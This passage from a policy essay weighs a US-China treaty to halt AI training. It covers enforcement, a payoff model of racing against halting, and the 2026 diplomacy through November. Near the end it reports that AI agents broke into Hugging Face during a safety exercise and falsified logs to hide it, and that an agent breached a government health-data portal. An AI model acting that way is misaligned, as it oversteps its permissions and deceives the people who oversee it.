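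Barring an accused member from voting would not help in a council of two, because the accuser would then be the only judge. The council of fifteen could find against the United States or China by majority vote, but enforcing that finding would require a state willing to attack a nuclear power. Even with this council, the ban would be much easier to enforce against weak states than powerful ones.

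A better safeguard would be to require a second state, from outside the attacker's alliances, to confirm the evidence before any use of force. Like a second inspection, this would prevent many false accusations but cause more real violations to be missed. It would help much less if both states relied on the same informant.

Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make withdrawal harder, which could also restrain the strongest members. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. States could also keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it. Any of these measures would let a state stop its rival's project without bombing it.

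Such controls would have to be in place before a dispute began, and they would not cover chips that an outsider made itself. Governments could also use the controls as a weapon in other disputes. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, the United States or China could shut down AI systems that the other's banks and hospitals relied on, even if neither had broken the agreement.

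## Whether the United States and China would accept limits

A treaty that halts AI training would require the United States and China to restrain themselves before restraining anyone else. The United States would give up a lead it hopes to extend, and China would risk making its second place permanent. Both might still prefer a halt if they thought a race would probably end with nobody in control of the winning system.

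### What each government would give up

A simple model can compare a race with a halt that both sides keep. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth 0, and a loss of control costs both countries 100. A halt roughly preserves their present positions, which are worth 60 to the United States and 40 to China. If a state expects to win with probability *w*, and the race brings disaster with probability *r*, racing is worth

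100*w*(1 − *r*) − 100*r*

If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it does better by racing unless *r* is above about 11%. If China agrees, it gives itself a 20% chance and prefers the halt even when there is no danger. If China instead thinks each side has a 50% chance, it prefers the halt only when *r* is above about 7%.

| Situation | Risk above which the United States prefers a halt | Risk above which China does |
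|---|---|---|
| Both put American chances at 95% | 18% | Any risk, even zero |
| Both put American chances at 55% | Any risk, even zero | 3% |
| The United States expects to win at 80%, China at 50% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, but winning is worth 200 | 38% | 30% |
| The same, but disaster costs 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

When the two governments agree about the odds, a bigger lead makes the halt less attractive to the leader and more attractive to the follower. A halt is harder to negotiate when both are optimistic, as in the last three rows, where their estimated chances of winning add up to 130%. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks talks on cooperation are complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

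Both beliefs are reasonable, because the size of the gap depends on whether one looks at models or chips. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind in models. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He was defending American chip policy, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. Officials in Washington can expect the gap to grow if they look at chips, and officials in Beijing can expect it to close if they look at models.

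The other two inputs depend on what leaders believe. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A president who means this literally puts *r* close to zero and, according to the table, would accept a halt only in a near tie. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, its leaders may put less value on winning and so give up less by accepting a halt. But they may also see less danger, since leaders who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to fear losing control of it.

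Negotiators could also change what the halt is worth to each side. If American concessions moved five points to China, the halt would be worth 55 to the United States and 45 to China. China's threshold in the third row would fall from 7% to 3%, but the American one would rise from 11% to 14%.

Access to chips is the obvious concession for the United States to offer. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping further export controls is very important for China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests, in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That is sensible for talks about sharing good practice, but in talks about a halt it would remove the best concession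 the United States has to offer.

### What the two governments have said and done

In July 2025 the United States and China published rival AI plans within days of each other. The American *AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It asks federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, but its main aims are faster development, more data centres and exports of American technology to allies. It also calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

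At a conference in Shanghai three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would help countries coordinate their rules and give poorer ones better access to AI, but the proposal included no cap on training. Researchers had described similar models for standards and shared benefits in 2023.

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Rivals can agree on that goal fairly easily because neither has to give anything up.

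The new dialogue's first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the talks concern superintelligence in the usual sense. China's foreign ministry calls the talks an AI dialogue and, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, said of the American name only that it "respects the US side's wording".

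Much about the channel was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the rules should cover what countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also says the two sides should define a "major risk" before they discuss anything more complicated. A shared definition would also help with a treaty, since negotiators cannot agree on how large *r* is if they mean different things by disaster.

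Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

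UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent expected it to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Rules on release would still let companies train any system they liked and use it internally, which is where automated AI research would happen.

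#### The American refusal

The United States has rejected the kind of limit that a treaty would impose. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In late September, he and six technology companies had signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and China could not treat it as a limit on the United States because the companies are free to drop it.

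UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that Bessent also considers an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he links to cyberattacks. If the government sees its lead as a safety measure, evidence that AI is dangerous becomes a reason to go faster, and a halt would look risky even to officials who took the danger seriously.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls protect the American lead, but they may make a later treaty harder to verify. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. Scher and colleagues want chip production to stay in a small group of countries because inspectors would rely on bottlenecks in the supply chain.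 A separate Chinese industry would give inspectors a second supply chain to monitor, mostly inside China, one of the countries they most need to check.

#### The Chinese position

Chinese officials speak much more warmly about governance. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States and called for a fair, UN-centred system of global governance.

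None of these statements proposes a limit on training, and China gives up little by supporting human control while the most advanced laboratories are American. The emphasis on fairness suggests that China would resist a halt that left it permanently behind. MIRI's draft would give China a veto, which no American ally would have, but it would have two governments make decisions instead of the United Nations.

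Beijing would find a consortium limited to American allies even harder to accept. In November, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

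Chinese scholars have reasons to doubt that the United States would honor a halt. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV that it would not change the American choice of strategic competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both judgements fit the model above, in which a confident leader can hold talks at little risk but has little reason to stop.

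The talks also depend heavily on two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump is 80 and has two years left in office, while a halt like the one MIRI proposes might last decades. A formal American treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and so support from both parties. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

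### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Restraint has wider support outside the two governments, but its supporters want different things. The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 petition, calls for a conditional "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but does not specify who would enforce it or whether a joint laboratory could ever build such a system.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes more modest measures: external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic and its competitors would continue to develop more capable models.

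The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari goes further than either. In November she called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who wrote the MAIM strategy with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had written that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. As VOA describes the essay, he urged researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy, which is different from asking governments for a ban.

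It would therefore be a mistake to count all these people as supporters of a treaty. Someone who wants to slow down may oppose a ban because it would end the work, and supporters of a ban may think that a slower race would still end in disaster. None of these appeals is for an exclusive consortium.

The two governments may still find a slowdown easier to accept than a halt. In the earlier example, the United States puts its chance of winning at 80% and China puts its own at 50%. If an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of disaster, racing is worth 62 to the United States and 35 to China. A slower race that halved the risk without changing either side's chances would be worth 71 and 42.5. Both would prefer it to the unrestrained race and to the halt, which is worth 60 and 40.

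This result holds only if the slower race reduces the risk enough. If the risk fell only from 10% to 9%, China would get 36.5, less than from a halt. The result also assumes that each side could tell whether the other was slowing down. Inspectors would find it harder to check whether a country was following a rule to "proceed more cautiously" than one such as "no training above 10^24 FLOP", which specifies what to look for.

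#### Public opinion

Surveys suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

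Neither result shows that voters would accept a halt lasting several decades, a ban on research or an attack on a foreign data centre. People can also support a rule in a survey without caring enough about it to change their vote.

Public opinion may be more favourable to AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about everyday products, and people in a country with censorship may answer cautiously. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that public pressure would push Beijing towards a halt.

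### A staged path

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. An appendix to their draft describes six stages that could lead to it, which they present as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Closest step by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule out certain uses of AI, promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips | An unwritten understanding on military decisions |
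| 2 | Open secure channels, describe their most consequential systems to each other every year, and announce large training runs in advance | An agreement to set up a channel for incidents |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them | None announced |
| 4 | Put the agreement into force with other countries | None |
| 5 | Use the halt to work on alignment, misuse and concentrated power | None |
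| 6 | Build superintelligence safely | None |

The governments agreed on an incident channel from the second stage without making the promise about cyberattacks from the first. That promise would probably be harder to obtain, because both countries value their ability to attack each other's networks, and MAIM depends on that ability.

The first two stages have clear benefits even if no treaty follows. Advance notice of a large training run could prevent a rival from mistaking it for a secret rush to build superintelligence. The annual disclosures would give inspectors a record of the capacity and location of data centres to check against later, without revealing model weights or algorithms.

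However, progress through these stages would be weak evidence that the third was coming. Talking, tracking and notifying leave the American lead intact and let China continue to catch up. The third stage is the first that requires either country to give up something it badly wants. McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries will agree to.

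Scher and colleagues warn that moving slowly also has a drawback, because chips will spread and supply bottlenecks may loosen while governments talk. They therefore list measures that countries could take at once, including locating AI chips, developing ways to verify their use and avoiding secret data centres. These measures would keep a treaty possible without requiring countries to support one yet.

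### Whether a serious incident would change minds

MIRI answers doubts about political will by pointing out that many policies look impossible until shortly before governments adopt them. It suggests that governments could act quickly after a crisis or near miss, under popular pressure, or if policymakers came to understand the danger better.

The Cold War supports part of this argument. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal grew greatly in the meantime. A delay of almost ten years would be far too long if rivals in AI are six months apart.

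The incidents of 2026 have so far had a similar but weaker effect. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. In September the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, and Triolo expects them to use it to report unauthorised access by autonomous agents, among other events.

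The incidents probably made that channel seem more urgent, but Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May, when a more prominent worry was that hackers might exploit Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release. After the incidents, the American government tightened its chip controls and repeated its opposition to limits. On this evidence, moderate incidents lead governments to communicate more while they continue to compete.

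They are not a full test of MIRI's argument, because the harm was limited and fell mostly outside China. An AI system that shut down hospitals in both countries would put far more pressure on both governments.

Even then, the governments' response would depend on what they thought had happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the model above, an accident raises *r*. If both governments raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 12%, they would switch from racing to a halt. An attack that showed how powerful AI could be as a weapon might instead double the value of winning. Their thresholds would then rise to 38% and 30%, so both would continue to race at a risk of 12%.

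Governments might not know which kind of incident they were facing. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. A working hotline could therefore matter more to a future treaty than its modest purpose suggests. If Beijing could use it to quickly show Washington that a rogue system had acted without orders, the incident might lead to negotiations on a halt instead of a faster race.
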